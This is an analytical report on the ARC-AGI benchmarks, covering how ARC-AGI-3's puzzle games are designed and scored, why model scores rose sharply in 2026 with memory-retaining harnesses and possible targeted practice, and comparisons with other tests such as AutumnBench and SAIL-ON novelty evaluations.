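A correct grid can also come from a rule the designers did not intend. In the worked example, sorting the columns would have given the correct grid if the 6 had been above the 8. Beger and colleagues therefore asked each model to state its rule as well as its answer. They classified the rules by hand as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong, and compared them with rules people had given for the same puzzles.

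In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude's rule was to output the second smallest of the values that appeared least often. It fitted the examples and happened to give the right answer. In another puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead ranked the objects by size, breaking ties by the numerical order of their colour codes, and removed the first two. Its rule worked on the examples but failed on the test grid.

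When puzzles were presented as digits, the best models stated the intended rule considerably less often than people did, even where their accuracy was similar. When puzzles were presented as images, the models struggled to produce the right grid, but a substantial share of the rules they stated were the intended ones. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' grasp of the concepts with digits and understated it with images.

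A model may not have used the rule it stated to find its answer, but the answer agreed with the rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked. The researchers had people's rules only for puzzles those people had solved, and classifying rules as intended or unintended required judgement. The models date from the first half of 2025, so the results do not show which rules the much higher-scoring models of 2026 use.

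A solver that finds an unintended rule may still be reasoning well. One that receives the grid as digits may reasonably use the fact that 6 is less than 8, while people who see colours have no such order to use. Some of the difference between people and models may therefore come from the form in which each receives the puzzle. Puzzle designers can catch some unintended rules by choosing test grids on which those rules give a different answer from the intended one, as the worked example does by placing the 8 above the 6.

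## How ARC-AGI-3 builds and scores games without instructions

In place of the worked examples of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 has 135 small video games that the player has to learn by playing.

### The format, and a first attempt at one game

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. A game offers some or all of seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. After each action the player receives a new screen, or a short series of screens if something moves. Nothing changes between actions, so a model can reason for any length of time before the next one.

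Every game has at least six levels. The 25 public games have 183 levels in total, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper on an agent that writes programs to model unfamiliar games. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels add mechanics and combine them. The designers avoided games that repeat a single mechanic at increasing scale. They also keep the games' informal names private and publish only four-character codes, because a name could give away the goal.

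In the public game ls20, a first-time player sees a maze with some small patterns in and around it. Pressing a direction key shows which shape the player controls. Pressing it again next to a wall shows what blocks the way. A gauge at the edge of the screen could be a countdown, a score or decoration, and the player can find out only by making more moves.

When the player's piece steps on a certain switch, an icon in a distant part of the screen changes. A player who watches only the piece will conclude that the switch does nothing, but one who notices the icon might guess that it has to match another pattern in the maze. The player can test this guess by changing the icon, moving to the pattern and seeing whether the next level appears. No written message confirms a guess. The player has three lives, but every action counts towards the score. The human baseline for this level is about ten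 actions.

### Attempts to rule out knowledge and perception

The games rely only on core knowledge, which here includes simple physics (such as gravity and bouncing) and the idea that some objects pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures of things like keys or flowers, and no conventions such as green for "go". Training on the whole web should therefore give a model little advantage.

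Knowledge of other games could still help. ARC Prize's early announcement of *ARC-AGI-3* criticises older research on Atari games because the agents could not generalise beyond memorised pixels and the research had no truly hidden test set. The designers therefore tried to make each game unlike existing video games and the others in the collection.

ARC Prize treats two of its own games as probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than their separate solutions combined. If each game has a 200-line solution, the pair fails when a single program of 200 lines or fewer solves both. But if the two solutions have 150 lines in common, a joint program needs 250 lines, which is only 37.5% shorter than 400, so the pair passes. The test catches near-duplicates but allows substantial overlap, and a system that has practised on many such games could benefit from whatever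 they share.

ARC Prize also had programs press buttons at random, for up to a million steps, to check that players could not win by luck. For some levels, it mapped the reachable states and calculated the chance of a random win. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the limit as one win in 10,000 tries. But random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries, so the limit evidently does not apply to tutorial levels, where the designers accept an occasional lucky win.

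Most of the games are secret. ARC Prize published 25, keeps 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models over the internet, and reserves another 55 for its competition. It made the hidden games harder and gave them mechanics that overlap little with those of the public games. The hidden games are therefore out-of-distribution relative to the public set, but not necessarily relative to a company's training data. To show that public scores prove little, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

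Perception is harder to rule out. Turn-based play removes the need for quick reactions, but a language model receives each screen as text describing 4,096 cells. Banwait (2026) argues in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* that this is the main obstacle. Banwait gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in several forms. The model spent 200 to 300 actions without finishing when it received the grid as numbers. It finished in 12 to 24 actions with a picture, and in 6 when it also had a description of the scene's structure and could run code.

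This was a single trial on an introductory level, so the exact numbers mean little. In a second test, on a harder level, the model failed with screenshots alone but won in 6 actions after a briefing on what each object was and how the mechanics worked. Banwait concludes that faulty perception had caused the failure. But the briefing also gave away most of what a player is supposed to discover.

ARC Prize had drawn the opposite conclusion from the Duke University test, which also used the text format. But the Duke harness let the model run Python code on its record of earlier screens, so the high score does not show that a model can easily read the grid without code. Both findings could be right, so a low score without code or pictures may partly reflect difficulty reading the grid.

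### The human players

ARC Prize tested the games on members of the public in San Francisco, in 90-minute sessions. Each participant received $115 to $140 for attending, plus $5 for each game solved. They had one attempt at each game and were prompted to stop after 20 minutes, with a firm limit of 30 minutes. The paper reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants.

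ARC Prize accepted a game only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it finished every level, and it revised or dropped the other games. As with ARC-AGI-2, the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that every person can solve them all.

The published records show how large the difference is. They cover 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145, or 42%, ended with every level solved. Results varied widely between games:

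| Game | People who tried it | People who finished every level |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| cd82 | 11 | 8 |
| ls20 | 13 | 6 |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |

OpenAI estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. This is a better guide than Alberto's claim that humans "reliably score >90%" on the benchmark, which the records do not support. The average on the hidden games is probably below 48%, since ARC Prize made those harder for people as well as machines.

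Even these figures may slightly overstate how well the public performed. ARC Prize did not count sessions of 30 actions or fewer as attempts. It also excluded participants who rushed through many games and abandoned the difficult ones, because it thought they had misunderstood the payment scheme.

### How the score works

The Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE) score compares an agent's action count on each level with a human baseline. To set the baseline, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed the level by how few actions they used and takes the middle one. If there are two in the middle, it takes the slower. With either four or five finishers, the baseline is the person in third place. Then

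level score = (baseline actions ÷ agent's actions)²

An unsolved level scores 0. A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. The total score is the unweighted average of all game scores. Reasoning, tool calls and anything else that leaves the game unchanged do not lower the score.

Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions. An agent solves the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions and gets no further.

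| Level | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.0625 | 3 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | unsolved | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | unsolved | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 1.6875. Dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a score of 11.25%, although the agent completed 60% of the levels. Had it matched the baseline on the three levels it completed, it would have scored 6/15, or 40%. The extra actions therefore lowered its score by 28.75 points, and the unsolved levels lowered it by the other 60. The paper also uses five levels in its examples, although it requires at least six. In a six-level game, the weights add up to 21, and the same play would score 8.0%.

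ARC Prize scores each level separately because levels differ so much in length. In the game vc33, people need about 50 actions on level 6 and fewer than 5 on level 1. If the score added up all the actions, a few wasted actions on level 6 would hide how efficiently level 1 was played.

An agent that beats the baseline can earn more than 1 on a level, which helps make up for a slow level elsewhere. However, a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that solves three levels out of five can score at most 40%. Each level's score is also capped, but the paper gives two different caps. Its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which allows a level score of up to 1.3225, while its text gives the maximum as 115%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the official documentation, also limits a level's score to 1.15, as does Banwait's version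 of the formula.

The discrepancy can't raise a score above 100%, and it hardly mattered while models were solving almost nothing, but it could matter for a fast agent. If the baseline is 10 actions per level and an agent matches it on the first three levels, then takes 14 actions on the fourth and 8 on the fifth, it scores 97.7% by the paper's formula and 91.9% by its text.

To save money, ARC Prize also stops a model that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, which prevents it from playing the later levels. ARC Prize argues that the cut-off makes almost no difference because a level solved at that point would earn only 4%, but this ignores the points available on later levels. In the five-level example, an agent that learned slowly, taking 60 actions to understand the first level, and then matched the baseline on the rest would score 93.5% without the cut-off and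 0% with it. Such a run may be rare, since the first level is meant to be easy.

### Objections to the score

Critics dislike the squared penalty because it combines how much of a game an agent solved with how efficiently it played. An agent that finishes all six levels of a game with five times as many actions as people scores 4%. That is less than the 4.8% scored by an agent that matches people on the first level and then gets stuck, even though the second agent may have learned only how to move.

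ARC Prize squares the ratio because a plain ratio would give half marks for taking twice as many actions as a person, which it considers too generous to wasteful play. It had seen such play in a 2025 trial competition, where the two best entries explored as many actions as they could in the hope of finding a winning combination. The first-placed entry scored 12.58%. Squaring discourages this approach and fits Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning. But ARC Prize could still report the share of levels completed next to each RHAE score, which would distinguish the two agents above.

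The penalty may also matter less than its critics fear. ARC Prize observed in its September 2026 analysis of GPT-6 Astra that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people. If so, most low scores come from unsolved levels rather than slow play.

Another objection is that the baseline was better than a typical player. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, The Decoder reported that the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players and that the score for each level was capped at 1. Under those rules, most people would have scored below 100% even on levels they solved. ARC Prize later changed the baseline to the middle finisher and raised the cap to 1.15, and the April version of the paper uses the new rules.

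ARC Prize gave two reasons for the change. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice made the lowest action count impossible to reach, so a very demanding baseline partly rewarded luck. Under the old cap, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still could not reach 100%. ARC Prize said the overall effect was half a percentage point for both people and AI. That seems too small for people, since a player who needs 20% more actions than the old baseline, and exactly matches the new one, goes from 69% to 100% on that level.

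The new baseline still excludes everyone who failed to complete the level, so it doesn't represent a typical person. On the final level of bp35, only two of the 14 players finished. The slower of the two sets the baseline under the new rule, but the old rule also used the second-best player, so the change made no difference there. Final levels also carry the most weight. A score of 100% therefore means matching the middle of those who succeeded, who can be a small and unusually able group on the hardest levels.

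It is also unclear whether people and models had the same briefing. ARC Prize maintains that they received identical information: the same prompt, a list of the available actions and no mention of ARC. The models' prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It doesn't mention that the number of actions matters, and OpenAI confirms that models are not told how ARC Prize will score them. But some human testers reset levels they had solved and played them again to improve their efficiency, so at least some of them must have known or guessed that fewer actions were better. A model that thinks only winning counts has no reason to use fewer actions. ARC Prize could measure the effect by adding a sentence about action counts to the models' prompt.

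The playing conditions also differed in other ways. People saw a coloured picture, while models received text. But people had a time limit and no scratch pad, while models can reason without a time limit between actions and keep written notes between turns. These differences do not obviously favour either side overall, but they make RHAE less reliable for judging how close a model is to a person than for comparing models under the same conditions.

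## Why ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1% to nearly 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, no leading model scored above 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. The March and September results come from different harnesses, and other well-known scores come from different sets of games.

| Date (2026) | System | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.50% |
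| May | GPT-5.5 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | Standard | 30.2% |
| 29 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| 29 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
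| 4 December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 70.3% |
| 4 December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 100% |
| 4 December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | Standard | 81.2% |
| 4 December | Tufa Labs | Competition | Its own, offline | 72.56% |

The April change in scoring rules accounts for little of the rise. The Decoder reported that the best launch score under the original rules was 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Under the new rules in *ARC-AGI-3*, the best launch score was 0.50%, by Opus 4.6. With the same games and harness, the record rose from 0.50% to 81.2% by December.

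Many models still scored low. In ARC Prize's list of results, Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42% in October and Inception's Mercury 3 Preview scored 0.17%.

### How the early models failed

ARC Prize reviewed games played by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and found that the most common failure was the one from cd82, where Opus saw what each button did but did not combine those facts into a usable rule.

Both models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 took the maze game ls20 for Breakout, in which a ball knocks out bricks, and scored 0%. In other attempts, the models wasted moves on ideas from Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. The designers had tried to make outside knowledge useless, but the models still applied it where it was misleading.

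Opus and GPT-5.5 went wrong in different ways on ar25, a game of mirrored movement. Opus understood the mirroring by its fourth move and finished the first level. On the second level, it discovered at move 227 that the player could move the mirror line, but then started imagining rules about punching holes. GPT-5.5 also noticed the mirror effect, but kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing. ARC Prize concluded that Opus tended to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 had trouble committing to any.

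Lost memory could explain GPT-5.5's behaviour better than Opus's. A player that cannot remember its reasoning has to keep working out what the game is about, whereas Opus stuck with a mistaken answer. The evidence about GPT-5.5 is indirect, though, because the model did not return its reasoning in the official test. ARC Prize reran it in a mode that prompted it to explain its thinking, and that prompting may have changed how it played.

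### What retained reasoning and compaction do

A language model has access to information from earlier requests only if the harness or the company's server supplies it again. On each turn of a game, the model receives the history and the current screen. It generates private reasoning, then replies with an action and perhaps a brief note. The harness carries out the action and adds the new screen to the history.

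The official harness left the model's private reasoning out of that history. Suppose on move 11 a model works out that stepping on a switch turned a distant icon, and plans to step on it twice more. On move 12 it can see the earlier screens and its last action, but not the plan. It has to notice the icon again and may reach a different conclusion. With retained reasoning, the model can carry on with the plan. In OpenAI's interface, the harness retains the reasoning by sending the previous response's identifier.

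Compaction deals with games too long to fit in a model's context window, the most text it can process at once. The official harness deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold no more than 42 screens. People need about 50 actions for level 6 of vc33, so a model that needed as many could lose the start of the level from its history before finishing it.

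Compaction replaces the old part of the history with a summary. A note such as "The switch turns the icon" takes far less space than the screens that revealed it. The summary may leave out a detail that matters later, but it can preserve a discovery that deletion would lose. OpenAI also says that deleting only the oldest messages keeps the window nearly full for much of the game, which can slightly impair a model's performance.

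With both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose by 25 points, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. The weights and the games were the same in both tests, so neither better training nor practice on similar puzzles can explain the difference. OpenAI published no score for either setting alone, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

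### Astra with and without the added memory

ARC Prize then ran its own similar comparison on non-public games. In its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, "Provider Adapter" means the harness with retained reasoning and compaction, and "Standard" means the harness that carries forward the notes the model selects.

ARC Prize tested Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it replies. The table lists each score with the cost of the whole run.

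| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the Standard harness, raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum added 24 points to its score and cut the cost by almost half, because it needed fewer moves. Effort barely changed the score with the adapter. This fits OpenAI's account of Sol. A model that loses its reasoning after every move has to reconstruct the game each time, and more thinking per move helps it do so.

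TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points to another run in which Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". If Astra did little private reasoning in that run, the adapter had little reasoning to retain. In that case, the benefit may have come mostly from the fuller record of the game, or from Astra reasoning in its visible replies.

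TNW also objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which its own launch coverage had done, because the first score comes from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness. The objection is right, but the headline goes too far, as a comparison of both models at maximum effort shows:

| Model | Games | Standard | With retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
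| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the model accounts for more than half of the 85.3-point rise from 13.3% to 98.6%, whether it is counted before or after the memory settings. If the settings are added first, they account for 25 points and the model for 60.3. If the model is changed first, it accounts for 49.4 points and the settings for 35.9. These shares are approximate because the calculation mixes two sets of games and two slightly different setups. But ARC Prize designed the hidden games to be harder, so using Astra's scores on them is unlikely to have exaggerated the model's share.

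Other companies' models depend on the added memory to different degrees. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one, a gap of about 48 points, compared with 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.7% on ARC Prize's November list. If that score came from an adapter, Fable's gap is only about 16 points. The three models score almost the same with adapters, so their differences on the Standard harness largely reflect how well they work with only their own notes.

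### Strategies built by hand and general tools

The Duke University harness, which included some of its developers' own strategy, raised Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on a game they knew but left it at 0% on one they didn't. ARC Prize keeps such harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wants to measure the model's intelligence, not the developers'. It has a separate community leaderboard for scores that developers report themselves.

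A harness can also give a model general tools without giving it a strategy. At the end of June, ARC Prize gave an award to The Duck, an entry by Tufa Labs that works similarly to the Duke harness. It ran Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, in a live Python session. The model could look at a picture of the board, read the raw grid or zoom in on a region, and it wrote its own code to analyse what it saw. Tufa Labs found that hand-crafted tools made the model play worse, and credited its progress to using images and to better underlying models.

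The runner-up used pictures too, but its model only chose actions and updated a written memory about every ten steps. The third-placed entry had software to generate several possible actions and choose between them, but its best run had that software switched off. These are the entrants' own accounts of what helped, not controlled experiments, but they suggest that elaborate hand-built strategy does not explain the high scores.

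The Duck also deleted its oldest messages, as the official harness had done. This did less harm, possibly because a model can store a discovery in a variable in the Duck's Python session and look it up later. Faisal describes a related method from Alexis Fox and co-authors, who won first prize for the best paper. Their method gives the model a complete history of what it has seen and done, and lets it search that history with code. The agent in *Schema* writes programs that model the game itself.

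By December, Tufa Labs had reached 72.56% on the competition games with an open system that runs offline. Fields Model came second with 71.16%, and Nvidia's team NVARC3 scored 59.30%, according to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. All three systems had to play hidden games, so unlike the Duke harness, they could not rely on a prepared solution to each one. However, the teams had months to tune their systems to this kind of game, which no human tester had.

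Scores on the public games are weaker evidence. The maker of the third-placed June entry found that they did not reliably predict results on the competition leaderboard. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims a score of 99.95% for Opus 5 with the company's general-purpose harness, compared with the official 30.2%. That would be a much larger effect than the one OpenAI found for Sol. But the company is reporting on its own product, and outsiders can normally test only on the public games, where even a program that replays human moves scores 100%.

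### Practice on similar games

Developers had time to prepare their models. ARC Prize previewed the format in the summer of 2025 and published 25 complete games in March 2026. By May, people and programs had played more than a million games, and ARC Prize was releasing recordings and the tools it used to analyse them. A company could use this material as a pattern for inventing thousands of other games, although memorising it would not solve the hidden ones.

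This method had already worked on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues report that NVARC, the winner of the 2025 competition, relied heavily on artificially generated data.

The scores give some reason to suspect that some models practiced on interactive puzzles. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, while Alberto gives a score of 1.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Yet Opus 5 improved much less on the private Witness puzzles. In ARC Prize's list, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small have similar scores on ARC-AGI-2, at 83.9% and 81.7%, but very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, at 72.44% and 2.55%. Practice on interactive puzzles could produce this difference, but so could more training on long tasks of every kind, such as programming, or a difference in harness, which the list does not include.

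A company could test whether targeted practice caused the rise by training one copy of a model on invented puzzle games and another on an equal amount of unrelated long tasks. If only the first copy did well on ARC-AGI-3, and it did no better than the second in other unfamiliar settings, targeted practice would be the likely cause.

Even then, practice would explain only where the skill came from. A model may have learned from thousands of games to test buttons one at a time and write down what each does, habits that also help in a game with new rules. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, the model deserves less credit for its score because of the practice, but it still has the skill.

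### Astra's notes and its use of moves

Astra's shorthand notes stated each game's mechanics as logical rules. An invented example for ls20 might read "switch: icon turns 90°; exit opens if icon = target". A player with this rule can work out, before moving, how many times to step on the switch.

Opus 4.7 had no such rule in cd82, where the container's direction determines where the paint goes. A short rule is also easy to carry forward under the Standard harness.

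The move counts support the idea that Astra understood the games. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. A system that won by trying everything would have needed far more. If the 96% figure covers all levels, it must come from a run with the adapter, because beating the baseline on that many levels would give a score higher than 62.7%.

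Astra used few moves but a lot of computation. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize's payments to its human testers come to less than $30 per attempt. The score counts only actions, so a model can improve its score by thinking longer about each one. That may explain part of Astra's advantage at higher effort, though it scored 96.7% with effort set to "none", which suggests that it did not need long reasoning to play well.

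No published test isolates the effect of the shorthand. ARC Prize observed that the model with the best scores also wrote the most compact rules, but both could result from some other improvement. A direct test would limit Astra to notes of the same length in ordinary prose. A sharp drop in its score under the Standard harness would show that the symbolic form itself matters.

Gary Marcus has good reason to see Astra's notes as support for his view that a capable system needs explicit rules and a model of its world. The notes support his hybrid designs less strongly, because a neural network can write algebra as text without a separate symbolic component.

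Marcus's question about robustness also remains open. A few exact rules can describe the games completely because the games are deterministic and have closed-ended goals. A compact set of rules may leave out much of what matters when the same action can have different results, or when nobody has set the goal in advance.

### Whether the added memory reveals an ability or supplies one

OpenAI argues that the official harness understated Sol's ability. It trains its models to reason with their earlier thinking available, and runs them that way in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. The two settings contain no information about ARC-AGI-3, so Sol cannot have learned how to play from them.

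ARC Prize originally chose a plain harness to expose models' weaknesses and to treat every company alike. It also argued that a general intelligence should not need outside help with a new task, since ordinary people do not. Chollet still rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark, but he accepts general settings. Responding to OpenAI's results, he said in remarks quoted by The Decoder that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", which he considers acceptable if the settings and the cost are clear.

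Testing models equally was hard even with one harness. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude. If it did, part of the gap between Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2% in July came from the interface.

OpenAI has the stronger argument about Sol. A test that removes memory cannot measure how well a model learns from experience, because an agent that cannot remember its first try at a fork does worse than one that can, however well it reasons. But even with its memory restored, Sol scored below the average human tester. Astra did much better than Sol under both conditions, so Sol must have lacked something besides memory.

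The Standard harness measures how well a model decides what to write down, which matters less with the adapter. People need this skill on long projects, and a model would need it for a task too long for any context window. Compaction still requires this skill, because a summary has to keep the right things, but it makes summarising a built-in step instead of leaving the model to do it while it plays.

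Reactions to Astra depended partly on which score people looked at. On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called the model "a meaningful step change" and praised how efficiently it learned. In his own post for ARC Prize, he gave both scores and said the foundation was not claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence. Willison, an independent commentator, was impressed by the 99.9% but noted that it relied on a harness and that the score was lower without it. Alberto had estimated in July that models would master the benchmark by the end of the year if the trend continued. With the adapter, this happened less than two months later.

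ARC Prize predicted in March that good ideas from harnesses would eventually become part of the models. It gave the example of chain-of-thought prompting, where users asked models to write out their steps and developers later trained models to do so unprompted. The later Standard scores suggest that something similar is happening with memory. Fable 5.2's 81.2% is more than twice Sol's score with both settings on, and Fable had only the notes it saved.

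## Other games, simulated robots and real work

If the gains on ARC-AGI-3 reflect a general ability to cope with unfamiliar settings, the same models should also improve at games by other designers, at controlling robots, and at real work not designed as a test.

### Games by other designers

Opus 5's lead on ARC-AGI-3 mostly disappeared on Guanghan Ning's private Witness puzzles. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 scored 43.4 on the puzzles and statistically tied with the open model Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize had put Fable-class models at around 20%, about 10 points below Opus 5.

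Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results did not rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. The puzzle whose rules Opus 5 stated before its first move used familiar mechanics, so it may not have tested novelty. The game on which Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 could be an exception. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, although it was far behind overall. These points are a good reason not to conclude much from two games, but they do not explain why Opus 5 improved so much less across the whole Witness collection.

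Scoring might explain some of the difference. Under ARC-AGI-3's squared scoring, a model that halves its moves on a level can quadruple its score. The same progress would look smaller on a test without squaring. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved broadly on Witness, but by less. He expects developers to train hardest for the best-known test, and then for a wider range of puzzles as researchers add unusual cases. He thinks models became good at programming in the same way.

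A text adventure gives some evidence from outside grid puzzles. The blogger derekjames, in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, reports that Opus 5 was the first model to finish his dungeon. In one room it guessed that a crank turned the entrance hall, walked east to check, found nothing changed and dropped the idea. It then guessed that the crank opened a lock and tested that too. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to require this kind of exploration. However, the blogger had adjusted his harness the night before, which may partly explain the model's success.

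Another way to prevent targeted practice is to hide what the test is about. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* has 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game that Epoch AI refuses to name. But the model only has to pick the best next move, so the test does not require it to explore.

### AutumnBench

A player can win a level with a wrong idea of how the game works, as Opus 4.7 did in ka59. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested what players had learned about an environment separately from whether they could win. Its benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds. The player first explores one with no goal or reward, may reset it at any time, and decides when to stop. The player knows what type of test will follow but not the specific question.

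There are three types of test, which makes 129 problems in all:

- **Prediction.** The player watches a recorded run with part of the screen hidden, and picks the hidden part of the last screen from six options.
- **Change detection.** One rule changes while the player is using the environment, and the player has to say when. A late answer earns partial credit and a premature one earns nothing.
- **Planning.** The player has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without resets.

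| Model | Prediction | Change detection | Planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% | 39.9% |
| o3 | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% | 27.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2% | 9.5% | 34.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 20.3% | 14.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.5% | 7.7% | 20.9% | 15.7% |

The human score of 90.2% is based on the 80th-percentile score on each problem, so it is higher than a typical person's. Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and collected 20 attempts at each problem. They chose the 80th percentile because some participants made little effort. Where an answer is either right or wrong, five successes out of 20 are enough for full marks. A crowd guessing at random would get full marks on about 23% of the prediction problems, while a single guesser would get 17% right. The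 human score therefore shows that nearly every problem was solvable by a sizeable minority of participants. Each model had only one attempt per problem, so the true gap is probably smaller than it looks, though it is unlikely to vanish.

People and models explored differently. Resets made up about an eighth of the different actions people tried, while Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 environments. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, which suggests they were changing one thing at a time to see its effect. Models repeated themselves much less.

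In one environment, Claude 4 Sonnet moved a blue cell to the left edge, where it got stuck. The model had listed "reset" among its available actions, but it kept trying other things and then went on to the test. The test recording showed the cell moving up and down without a key press, which the model had never seen.

However, poor exploration can't account for most of the gap. The researchers measured what share of each environment's rules took effect while the player explored. It was 92.5% for people and 82.5% for Claude 4 Sonnet, which still scored only 25.6% on the tests. The model had evidently encountered most of the rules without learning to use them. Some rules may have little visible effect, or take several observations to work out, so these percentages overstate what a player could have learned.

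Losing access to their earlier reasoning may have made the problem worse for the models. They could see every earlier screen and keep written notes, but the software, like ARC-AGI-3's official harness, did not return their private reasoning on later turns. Prompt wording also mattered for at least one model. On a subset of 24 problems, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 26% with the original prompt and 6% with a refined one. However, no wording brought any model close to the human score.

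Warrier and colleagues found that in 18 of the 43 environments, more expensive models did not do steadily better, and suggested that reasoning has limits that scaling would not remove. But they had compared five different models ranked by price. Testing the effect of extra computation would require varying it for one model.

Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 but solved more than half of AutumnBench's planning problems, so its near-zero ARC-AGI-3 score did not mean that it could learn nothing about a new environment. Across the six models, AutumnBench scores had a rank correlation of 0.89 with scores on a programming test and only 0.26 with scores on a mathematics competition. This is some evidence that learning a grid world has more in common with programming than with mathematics, but six models are too few to estimate either correlation precisely.

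### Rules that change partway through

Opus 4.6 was much better than o3 at planning but no better at noticing that a rule had changed. An earlier research programme, SAIL-ON, focused on such changes. DARPA, the US military's research agency, set it up to develop AI that could handle situations its designers had not foreseen. *NovPhy* (2023) describes a physics-game test based on SAIL-ON and gives the programme's definition of novelty, which is a situation that violates an assumption in the agent's model of the world.

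One group of researchers invented the changes and another built the agents. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) lists the types of change, which ranged from new objects and actions to new rules and goals.

One test used the board game Monopoly. Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, describe how their agent performed in an evaluation by an independent team. In each trial, the agent played 100 games against three standard opponents. The evaluators changed something in one of the games and kept the change for the rest of the trial. They did not tell the agent's developers what might change.

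The evaluators scored detection and recovery separately. Detection was the share of trials in which the agent reported the change without having raised a false alarm beforehand. For recovery, they compared how often the agent won after the change with how often a standard agent had won before it. Four of the results show how far apart the two measures can be:

| Change | Detected | Games won |
|---|---|---|
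| None | – | 76.5% |
| Values such as rents or mortgage rates (medium difficulty) | 90% | 94.4% |
| Positions or colour groups of properties (hard) | 32% | 81.6% |
| New classes of object or action (hard) | 48% | 28.9% |

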